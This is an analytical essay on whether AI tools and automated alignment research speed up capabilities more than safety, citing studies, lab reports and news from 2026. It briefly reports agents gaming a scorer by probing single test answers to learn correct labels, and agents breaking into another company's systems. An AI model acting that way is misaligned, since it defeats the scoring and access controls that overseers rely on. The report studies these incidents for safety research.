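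Critics also worry that a respected customer will improve the developer's reputation. The opening post in *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* lists objections that founders hear, including the warning to people who test AI models that "You'll just safety-wash labs along the way", meaning that their work will make the labs look safer than they are. Similarly, if a well-known alignment group builds its tools on Claude, investors, officials and potential recruits may conclude that people who understand the dangers trust Anthropic.

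The group's approval could matter more than its fees. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that about 250 organisations each spend $10 million or more with Anthropic. If the group's example persuaded one more company to spend $10 million, that would have ten times the effect of the group's own $1 million. The approval also depends little on how much the group spends, so a group with free credits could give as much approval as one that pays.

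It is much less clear that anyone is persuaded in this way. Anthropic does present itself to investors as a safe developer, and the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to safety. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the document plays down both the dangers and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Business customers also seem to have more ordinary concerns. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, lower prices and a focus on agents that automate work.

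Researchers choosing where to work probably pay more attention to what safety organisations think, and officials deciding how closely to supervise a laboratory may too. A group that uses a developer's model can limit the effect on them by criticising the developer in public, since people are less likely to mistake a critic's use of the model for approval.

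## The view that the balance between safety and capabilities decides

On this view, a tool can be worth building even if the builder's fees, data or example slightly speed up the arrival of the next model, as long as the tool helps protective work more than dangerous work. The builder then has to estimate two effects instead of one, and people who hold this view disagree about whether anyone can be trusted to do that.

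### From Bostrom to AI tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. He thought that even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology, societies can affect the order in which technologies arrive by delaying harmful ones and speeding up protective ones. He applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed this idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They looked for technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend people against it, or replace it with something less risky. Alignment tools are mostly meant to make AI itself safer, while a tool that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences would defend people against the misuse of AI.

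Forethought narrowed the idea to AI applications in its 2025 case for AI tools. Forecasting and fact-checking tools should help people see dangers coming. Negotiation and verification tools should help rivals who all want to slow down but don't trust each other to do it. Research tools should speed up safety work directly, and Forethought thinks automating alignment research could turn a problem that nobody can solve in time into one that can be solved with enough computing power. It suggested that around 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already be focusing on such tools, and that the right share might later pass half.

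This approach is appealing partly because nobody needs permission to pursue it. A group can build a better negotiation tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous ability usually requires persuading every developer to hold back.

Forethought recommends some methods that go well beyond renting a model, including collecting specialised datasets for training and designing benchmarks, partly so that developers can train against them. Both are ways to make models more capable, so an organisation that follows this advice can't defend itself by saying that it leaves the models unchanged. It has to argue that the safety benefits outweigh the capability gains.

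Forethought discusses the limits of its case in the appendices. It considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress and thinks that building it would probably have very little effect on when advanced AI arrives. Automated research could have a larger effect, because methods for automating one field may help to automate another. For such tools, Forethought would compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of the extra time before advanced AI arrives if nobody built it, but it gives no figures for either.

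The benefit may also be short-lived, because the market may catch up with a charity's tool within a year or two. Better AI may make the charity's work trivial to repeat, or make it useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought recommends choosing neglected tools and favoring good datasets over scaffolds written for one model. It also thinks that a short-lived boost could still be vital at a critical moment. That is plausible, but the builder has to predict when that moment will be.

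Some of the tools could do harm without speeding up AI. Forethought warns that coordination tools might help a small clique hold on to power, or let people extort others by credibly committing to threats.

### An illustration with invented dates

A simple model shows how the balance works. Suppose that at the current pace a dangerous capability is 5 years away and adequate safety is 6 years away, so safety arrives 1 year late. If a tool makes safety work faster by a fraction *s* and capabilities work faster by a fraction *c*, then

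delay = 6 / (1 + *s*) − 5 / (1 + *c*).

All the figures below are illustrations, and no real tool is known to have effects this large.

| Tool | Safety work | Capabilities work | Safety arrives | Danger arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.00 years | 5.00 years | 1.00 year |
| Deception checker | 20% faster | 2% faster | 5.00 years | 4.90 years | 0.10 years |
| General research agent | 2% faster | 5% faster | 5.88 years | 4.76 years | 1.12 years |
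| Narrow safety test | 2% faster | no change | 5.88 years | 5.00 years | 0.88 years |
| Shared assistant | 10% faster | 10% faster | 5.45 years | 4.55 years | 0.91 years |

The deception checker brings the danger forward by about five weeks and safety forward by a year. The general research agent also helps safety, but it leaves the world worse off. It speeds up capabilities by 5%, so it would have to speed up safety by about 4.1% to break even, and it falls short of that.

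The shared assistant speeds up both kinds of work equally, yet the delay still shrinks, because safety work takes longer and the same percentage saves more time. An accelerationist who concludes from this that speeding up everything is good for safety is assuming that tools can speed up all safety work. Suppose that 2 of the 6 years of safety work are spent passing laws and training inspectors, which tools can't speed up. With the shared assistant, safety then arrives after 2 + 4/1.1 = 5.64 years, and the delay grows to 1.09 years. The deception checker still helps, but it leaves a delay of 0.43 years instead of 0.10.

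The model simplifies by treating both dates as known, though informed people disagree about them by decades. It assumes that developers adopt safety methods as soon as they exist, that the tool starts working today, and that it would never have existed otherwise. It also treats the two speeds as independent, although better AI models may help safety researchers, and an overhang may let abilities jump without a new AI model. A short delay is not necessarily a small risk, because five weeks might be long enough for an AI model to escape human control.

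### Measuring the side effects

Researchers can't observe these speed-ups directly, but they can test their methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed one such test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and introduced the term "capabilities externalities". Making a model safer without raising its general ability is a fairly clear gain. If a method raises both, its effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents but also do more damage.

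Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by being confident only when it is likely to be right, or by honestly reporting what it has worked out. Knowing more facts is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

In their test, researchers measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it raises scores that track general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. They can claim differential progress if the balance has improved. More cautious researchers can also show that the general scores barely moved.

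A builder could adapt this to an application. Suppose a scaffold raises the share of deceptive transcripts that a model catches from 60% to 80%. The builder could remove the instructions about deception and run the same scaffold on mathematics and programming problems. If the scores there stay flat, the scaffold is probably specific to its purpose. If they rise by ten points, it is a general-purpose scaffold, even if the builder markets it as a safety tool.

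The test is worth running, but it can't determine the balance by itself. Twenty points on deception and ten on mathematics are in different units, and nobody knows how many months of safety or capabilities work either is worth. The scores also don't measure fees or publicity, which may matter more for an application than anything its scaffold does.

Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on many neglected safety problems without advancing capabilities, and that they can wait for the rest of the field to produce the capabilities they need. An organisation that rents a frontier model to study deception is roughly following that advice.

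### A ratio or a minimum

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, and suggest avoiding capability externalities altogether as a more precautionary policy. The two policies can lead to different choices. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts that Hendrycks co-wrote, favours the stricter one and makes minimal externalities one of its three pillars. It argues that if safety research advances capabilities, it isn't safe to recruit thousands more people to do it.

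The disagreement became public in January 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing", according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*. In the forum discussion, one commenter agreed that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but argued that researchers should aim for minimal side effects instead of using the ratio to make decisions. The commenter's reasons were that researchers are uncertain about their effects, have strong incentives to make models more capable, and are good at persuading themselves that what they want to do is safe. Hospitals similarly discourage doctors from treating their own families, because people judge badly when they have a stake in the answer.

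The commenter was very probably Hendrycks. Dan H returned to the thread to defend the comment (*All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*), and other users address him as the leader of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded.

Another participant, who had done early work on training models with human feedback, thought the strict rule would be a serious mistake. It would rule out human feedback and much of the work on making models reliable, and would gain only small delays in return. This participant would rather have 10 units of safety progress with 1 unit of capabilities progress than 1 unit of safety with none, and proposed judging work by

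safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is how bad a unit of acceleration is compared with how good a unit of safety is.

The invented tools above fit this example if one unit is a 2% speed-up. The deception checker then adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and the narrow safety test adds 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities. The strict rule mistakenly favours the narrow test, which leaves a delay of 0.88 years, over the checker, which leaves 0.10. Using a literal ratio leads to the same mistake, because any amount of safety divided by zero acceleration is infinite. The subtraction avoids this, but somebody has to choose *X*.

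The participant also guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. In the five-year model, 1% is about 18 days. Safety work would have to become only about 0.8% faster to make up for that, which seems easy for a tenth of the field to achieve. The participant admitted that the estimate is rough. It also covers average research, and a single idea that every laboratory copies could speed up progress much more.

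Some of the dispute is about what counts as advancing capabilities. The participant pointed out that a model that confidently states falsehoods is hard to sell, so honesty research has a large commercial side effect. Dan H replied that making a product more valuable is not the same as making it more capable. He granted that safer models get deployed sooner and that this might bring dangers forward, but thought the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. Worrying about every such effect would also rule out too much, since even discussing the dangers of AI attracts attention and investment to it. This definition is convenient for application builders because it leaves out revenue, which is the critics' main complaint.

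They also disagreed about ChatGPT. The side favoring the strict rule cited OpenAI's alignment team as a warning, because its work on following instructions helped ChatGPT arrive early, and billions of dollars of investment followed. The other side blamed OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT free to everyone, and noted that Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot without publicizing it. Altman's account gives this some support, since he recalled that developers had access to the model for about ten months before OpenAI added a chat interface. If he is right, this partly excuses the alignment researchers but counts against application builders, because what set off the rush of investment was close to being an application on an existing model.

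Which rule is better depends on how lopsided the expected balance is. When it is as lopsided as the deception checker's, the estimate can be badly wrong and the tool will still help, because capabilities work would have to speed up by 25% to cancel the benefit. A builder who expects a 5% speedup for safety and 3% for capabilities has less room for error. If the true figures are reversed, the delay is 1.06 years instead of the expected 0.86. In close cases, a builder who wants the project to go ahead has good reason to follow the strict rule.

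### Abilities that help both sides

The balance is hardest to judge when a tool is meant to make AI better at thinking. Some safety researchers want to speed up the development of the abilities that alignment research needs most, such as reasoning about messy questions with no answer key. In *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a critic of this plan argues that ordinary AI research needs the same abilities, so improving them would speed up both kinds of research. The critic's example is "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts to get more careful answers. The phrase worked on many subjects and helped inspire the training of today's reasoning models, although it had looked like a harmless way to draw out an existing ability.

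The critic also argues that people defend such work inconsistently. Defenders say that laboratories have neglected these abilities, so a small group can make real progress. But when someone raises the side effects, they say that laboratories have already spent billions and made all the easy gains. Both claims can be true only if the abilities that help safety are separate from those that help AI research, and the critic doubts that they are. The critic would change their mind if shown a case where someone improved a narrow ability without finding a more general method.

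This problem affects part of Forethought's plan. A tool that checks whether a country is keeping to a treaty is probably narrow enough to avoid it, but a tool that automates safety research is not. Whether a forecasting tool avoids it depends on whether its builders improve its sources or its reasoning. The critic doesn't claim to know that building the broader tools is harmful on balance, but thinks other safety work, such as stopping models from recognising when they are being tested, looks as useful and less risky.

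Other people think this degree of caution is a mistake. In 2026, supporters of safety start-ups cited estimates that capabilities work gets about 250 times as much money as safety work. They argued that when safety is so far behind, finding projects that could do a lot of good matters more than avoiding every project that might do some harm.

Comparing budgets can make a project that helps both safety and capabilities look better than it is, because money is a poor measure of what spills over. Suppose safety gets $1 billion a year and capabilities $250 billion. A $10 million project that helped both equally would add 1% to safety and only 0.004% to capabilities. But a laboratory that adopts the project's best idea can apply it with a budget hundreds of times larger. It may also respond to a better alignment method by building more dangerous models until the risk returns to its earlier level,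 as one opponent of the start-ups warned. That would cancel the safety gain but leave the laboratory with more capable models.

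## The laboratories' case for using their own models on alignment and governance

A laboratory owns the weights of its models, so it can use its own alignment findings in the next training run. It can also quickly move resources between purposes. The software for running alignment experiments is nearly the same as the software for experiments that make models more capable, and both run on the same chips. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Their instructions determine whether they work on safety, so in principle Anthropic could assign all of them to alignment in an afternoon and return them to their previous work the next morning. No charity could afford to assign that many agents to alignment.

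The worry here is that the findings, software or agents will help colleagues make the next model more capable. The critics' argument about customers' fees doesn't apply, since a laboratory doesn't pay itself.

### The argument since 2022

OpenAI set out its plan in August 2022 in *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. The company would train models with human feedback, then train them to help people judge work too complicated to judge alone, and finally train them to do alignment research. The plan relied on the idea that alignment research is much easier for people to check than to produce. Leike and his co-authors also thought a model could help without matching people at everything, as long as it was good at alignment research. They admitted that even the weakest model able to help might be too dangerous to trust.

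Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment work, answered objections that December in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. One objection was that automating alignment research would help automate AI research in general. He replied that this would happen anyway, because AI researchers would surely think of automating their own work as soon as it became feasible.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) gave a different reason, arguing that some dangers might appear only in models close to human ability, so safety researchers need to work with frontier models and a laboratory concerned about safety has to have some. Anthropic sorted its own research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). It generally didn't publish its capabilities research, to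 avoid speeding up the field. The name "alignment capabilities" suggests that Anthropic already saw how much alignment and capabilities research overlap.

By 2026, the laboratories argued mostly that alignment research needed to keep up with capabilities research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from the fact that frontier models now help develop their successors, and asks whether they can give alignment researchers the same help. Leike had predicted in 2022 that somebody would automate capabilities research, and by 2026 Anthropic was doing so and citing it as a reason to automate alignment research too.

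### A weak teacher and nine agents

Leike had moved to Anthropic by then, and he co-authored the study behind that post. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open problem in alignment. People may one day have to supervise models much smarter than themselves, so the researchers used a weak model as a stand-in for people and asked how well it could train a stronger one.

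The main task was to look at two replies from a chatbot and predict which one people would prefer. The weak model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model had to learn from those labels. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. To take invented scores, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that recovers 0.23 of the gap produces a student that is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 produces a student that is right 79.4% of the time.

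Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. IFP misreads these results as a "97% performance improvement vs. 23%", when the percentages are shares of a gap. In the invented example, the agents' student is about 15 points more accurate than the researchers' student.

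The agents also had advantages in this comparison. They started from the researchers' own implementations and could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning old ones. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose, which let them learn the correct answer. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

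The best method also worked on new tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened the programming results. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it recovered 0.78 in the original experiment, so the researchers may not have tested the best method at full scale.

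People still chose a problem with a clear score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply and thoroughly when success is easy to measure, but Anthropic warns that it isn't easy to measure for most alignment problems.

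### Ten alignment failures

A second line of work uses agents to train away particular faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a similar attempt on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and inventing facts.

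For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small, openly available model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method. Each method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed, averaged over several tests so that a method got no credit unless it improved performance on every test.

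The agents closed between 26% and 96% of that distance, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. When other agents started from a person's idea, they did no better than agents that chose their own.

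This comparison is lopsided too, as Chen and colleagues say. The human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals. But it also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so most of the apparent difference comes from comparing a best attempt with an average one.

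The agents are not as cheap as their hourly rate makes them look. Each costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chip they train on, while a researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

To check whether the methods damaged general ability, Chen and colleagues tested each model on college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if a score fell by more than chance could explain. Instruction-following still fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. If the scores were independent and equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand tries. They aren't fully independent, but the pattern looks real, and Anthropic is too generous when it describes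 the fixes in its summary as working "without degrading capabilities".

The study's last experiment is the closest to what a laboratory would want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released version, after the full process, scored 72%. If later agents can take over much of that process, a laboratory will be able to make its models safer with less work. It may also be able to release them sooner, in which case the same tool will have sped up AI progress.

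### Tools for governance

The laboratories' governance tools are mostly less ambitious. One is the policy classifier, which applies written rules to large amounts of text. OpenAI described its version in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). An expert writes a rule and labels a few examples, and the model labels the same examples using only the rule. Where the labels differ, the expert prompts the model for an explanation and rewrites the unclear part of the rule. OpenAI claimed this could cut the time to develop a policy from months to hours.

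Anthropic also uses Claude to analyse how people use AI. In its system, Clio, Claude summarises each conversation without private details. Software groups similar summaries, Claude names the groups, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic has published figures from these analyses since early 2025. In the first set, 37.2% of queries came from computing and mathematical work, and people used Claude to help with a task (57%) more often than to do it for them (43%), according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Axios that society needs information about what AI is doing to the world. By January 2026, the analysis also covered Anthropic's API, which mostly serves businesses (Anthropic, 2026).

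A labour ministry can use these usage figures to plan retraining, but a laboratory can also use them, just as it can use its billing records, to decide what its next model should be good at. Usage analysis therefore has a clearer route to improving models than most governance tools do.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a tool that Google DeepMind built for public deliberation. Members of a small group write down their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A model drafts several statements that the group might accept, the members rank and criticise them, and the model revises the top-ranked one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. DeepMind fine-tuned the model for this task, which a customer renting access to a model might not have been able to do. But the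 model dated from 2022, so the work did not obviously advance frontier capabilities.

### How the laboratories count the work

Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic published some of this evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work fully autonomously in any area.

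The index probably includes alignment tasks. Anthropic reports the computing power it uses for safety as a share of its AI R&D, so it evidently treats safety as part of AI R&D. But the 26% is a single figure, so we can't tell from it whether Claude leads more of the safety work or more of the rest.

In one week in July, safety took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D computing. If safety also made up 6% of the tasks in the index and Claude led all of them, 20 of the 26 percentage points of work that Claude led would still come from other areas. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of people's time without much computing power, so safety's share of the tasks could well be larger. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers the computing estimates conservative and acknowledges the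 risk in having AI rate the work of AI.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Raj takes it to mean that safety received 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research, twice its share of research overall. That would help the laboratories' case, because agents would be devoting a larger share of their computing to safety than their human colleagues do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* takes it to mean that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing, which has no bearing on safety.

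The laboratories' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger precautions, mostly don't separate alignment research from capabilities research either. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher, including those who work on safety, a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. One threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is more specific and concerns automating teams that work on improving AI capabilities. A model that could automate only alignment research, if one could exist, wouldn't cross that threshold.

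In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) count safety research as AI R&D, but recommend that companies track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately. Their reason is that automation might speed up capabilities more, because progress on safety is harder to measure. They suggest testing models on safety and capabilities tasks and surveying staff in both kinds of team. A more demanding method is to run randomised trials in which some people work with AI and others without it.

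Staff surveys are easy to run, but they may not be reliable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of a February Anthropic risk report that deals with automated research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated.

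Anthropic found that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration, but in November METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, according to Globaia's account. The estimates differ mainly because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Test results also differ. IFP notes that Anthropic's Mythos models were on a faster trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

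The index is compatible with either answer. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, making it only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and those tasks may also be going faster, so the speed-up could be much larger than 1.35.

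### Whether the same agents could do capabilities research

The most obvious objection to automated alignment research is that an agent able to do it can also do capabilities research. Both of Anthropic's experiments support this. The agents read papers, wrote training code, ran experiments and kept whatever raised the score. If a researcher replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests, the agents could work the same way. Anthropic has published the code for both experiments, so other laboratories can make that change.

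The safeguards in the August study weren't designed to prevent capability externalities. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model worse at general tasks, but had no rule against methods that made it better. That is sensible if the aim is a useful, well-behaved model.

The agents' logs could also improve later models. Wen and colleagues point out that these logs record every failed idea as well as the successes, and would be useful for training future automated researchers. An agent that has learned from thousands of failed alignment experiments will probably be better at running other experiments.

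Leike's reply, that capabilities research will be automated anyway, is a claim about the counterfactual effect. It has become more convincing since 2022, because the laboratories have now automated a good deal of that research. An outside group can reasonably say that its own alignment agents make little difference to this automation. The argument is weaker for a laboratory such as Anthropic, because what would happen anyway depends partly on its own decisions, including how far to automate its own research.

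Anthropic can still argue, as it did in June, that if one laboratory paused alone, only the leader would change. If that is right, the choice is between automating both kinds of research and automating capabilities research alone, and the first is clearly better. But a laboratory can also automate one faster than the other. Suppose its engineers build an agent for alignment, then share it with everyone, and it makes all research computing 10% more productive. On the July figures, about 94% of that computing was used for something other than safety work, so the tool would help alignment, but most of the extra research would be on other things.

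A different objection is that the agents will be worse at alignment than they appear. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that people may combine even correct results into overconfident conclusions about safety. Training pushes agents away from the mistakes that reviewers catch, which leaves the ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, or offer arguments that people can't evaluate. Because copies of a model share weights, many of them can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

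If this is right, automation will advance capabilities more than alignment. It is fairly easy to confirm that a training method is faster or a mathematics score is better, but very hard to confirm that a model has no hidden aims. Chen and colleagues share part of this worry. They expect some serious faults to appear only in tasks lasting days, so agents will get feedback slowly and alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

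Defenders reply that agents can begin with the parts of alignment that people can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using agents for a huge amount of experimental work on better ways to evaluate AI, which would help people judge the harder research. Wen and colleagues similarly hope that a general method for weak teachers to train strong students could be used to train agents on problems without a clear score. This seems the best version of the laboratories' case, but it depends on results from small models carrying over to large ones, which the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did not show.

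### What the pauses covered

When laboratories pause other work, they have had to decide how to classify safety work. OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It announced in August that the pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Because this definition is based on the training's purpose, it would not cover alignment experiments.

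The pause OpenAI announced in September, after another incident with an agent, was much broader. It covered evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models as well as training, according to the Press Trust of India. An automated alignment researcher is a capable model using tools, so this pause would stop it too. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. By the end of November, it had released GPT-6.2, so it had either resumed some of this work or left that model out of the pause.

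A pause based on purpose lets alignment research continue, but someone has to decide what counts as alignment, and a laboratory in a hurry has a reason to define it broadly. A pause based on what the model is doing is easier to check, but it stops people from testing the models they are worried about.

Proposals for slowing the whole industry mostly take the first approach. IFP's pacing proposal, for instance, lists alignment research as one possible use of staff and computing power. Anthropic wants a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that the others are doing so. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that by mid-September Altman had joined Amodei in calling for slower development, though Amodei wanted government regulation and Altman thought companies could pace themselves.

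If an agreement exempts alignment research, outsiders will need to know how much of a laboratory's work is really alignment. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators see its internal data, and METR's November assessment was going to include a check on how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusions.

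## How much a tool can add to an unchanged model

When a model's weights stay fixed, anything a tool adds comes from the scaffold, and the gain can be large. In one test, a model solved about a fifth of the problems alone and nearly half with a scaffold. But gains vary greatly by task, a scaffold can multiply the cost of each answer, and the next model may make it unnecessary.

### How a scaffold helps

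A model that answers a hard question in one reply has to plan the work, do it and check it all at once. A scaffold can split up these steps. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a system that Google built for research mathematicians. In the paper's example, a mathematician wants to prove a limit on the size of a sofa that can get round both left-hand and right-hand corners. A coordinating agent first agrees the exact question with the mathematician, then divides up the work. One group of agents searches the literature, another writes a program to search through the possibilities, and a third runs that program on many computers at once. Other agents review the results, and the system records failed approaches so that later attempts can avoid them.

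Splitting a task into too many sub-goals can lower an agent's success rate. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026), success rates rose and then fell as the number of sub-goals grew, and the best number was different for each agent. Each extra stage leaves the agent less to work out alone but adds another place to fail. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 77% of the time and a chain of twenty only 36%.

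A scaffold can also provide tools, such as a place to run code. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run code while it played unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra began a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then wrote others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

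Another method is to collect many answers and choose one. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 29 attempts would include a right answer 95% of the time. The scaffold still has to select that answer. Many scaffolds pick the most common answer, but that fails when most attempts give the same wrong one.

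*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a way round this problem. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Land's system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Some treat the puzzle as text, some treat it as a picture, and some involve writing a program that turns the input into the output. Three copies of a judging model then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks the two answers it rates most likely to be correct. On 167 test items, this solved seven more than majority voting would have, and the judging accounted for only 13% of the total cost. On one puzzle, all 29 attempts were wrong, and the judges didn't find the right answer either, although they can propose their own.

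Finally, a scaffold controls the model's memory. A model can use only what is in its current input, so in a long task the scaffold has to select which earlier messages to resend. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this selection can affect scores. ARC-AGI-3 is the set of games on which ARC Prize tested Astra. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model's input included its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

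OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score because it was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra.

### The same model under different scaffolds

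ARC Prize tested Astra with its own standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. It repeated the test at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
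| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

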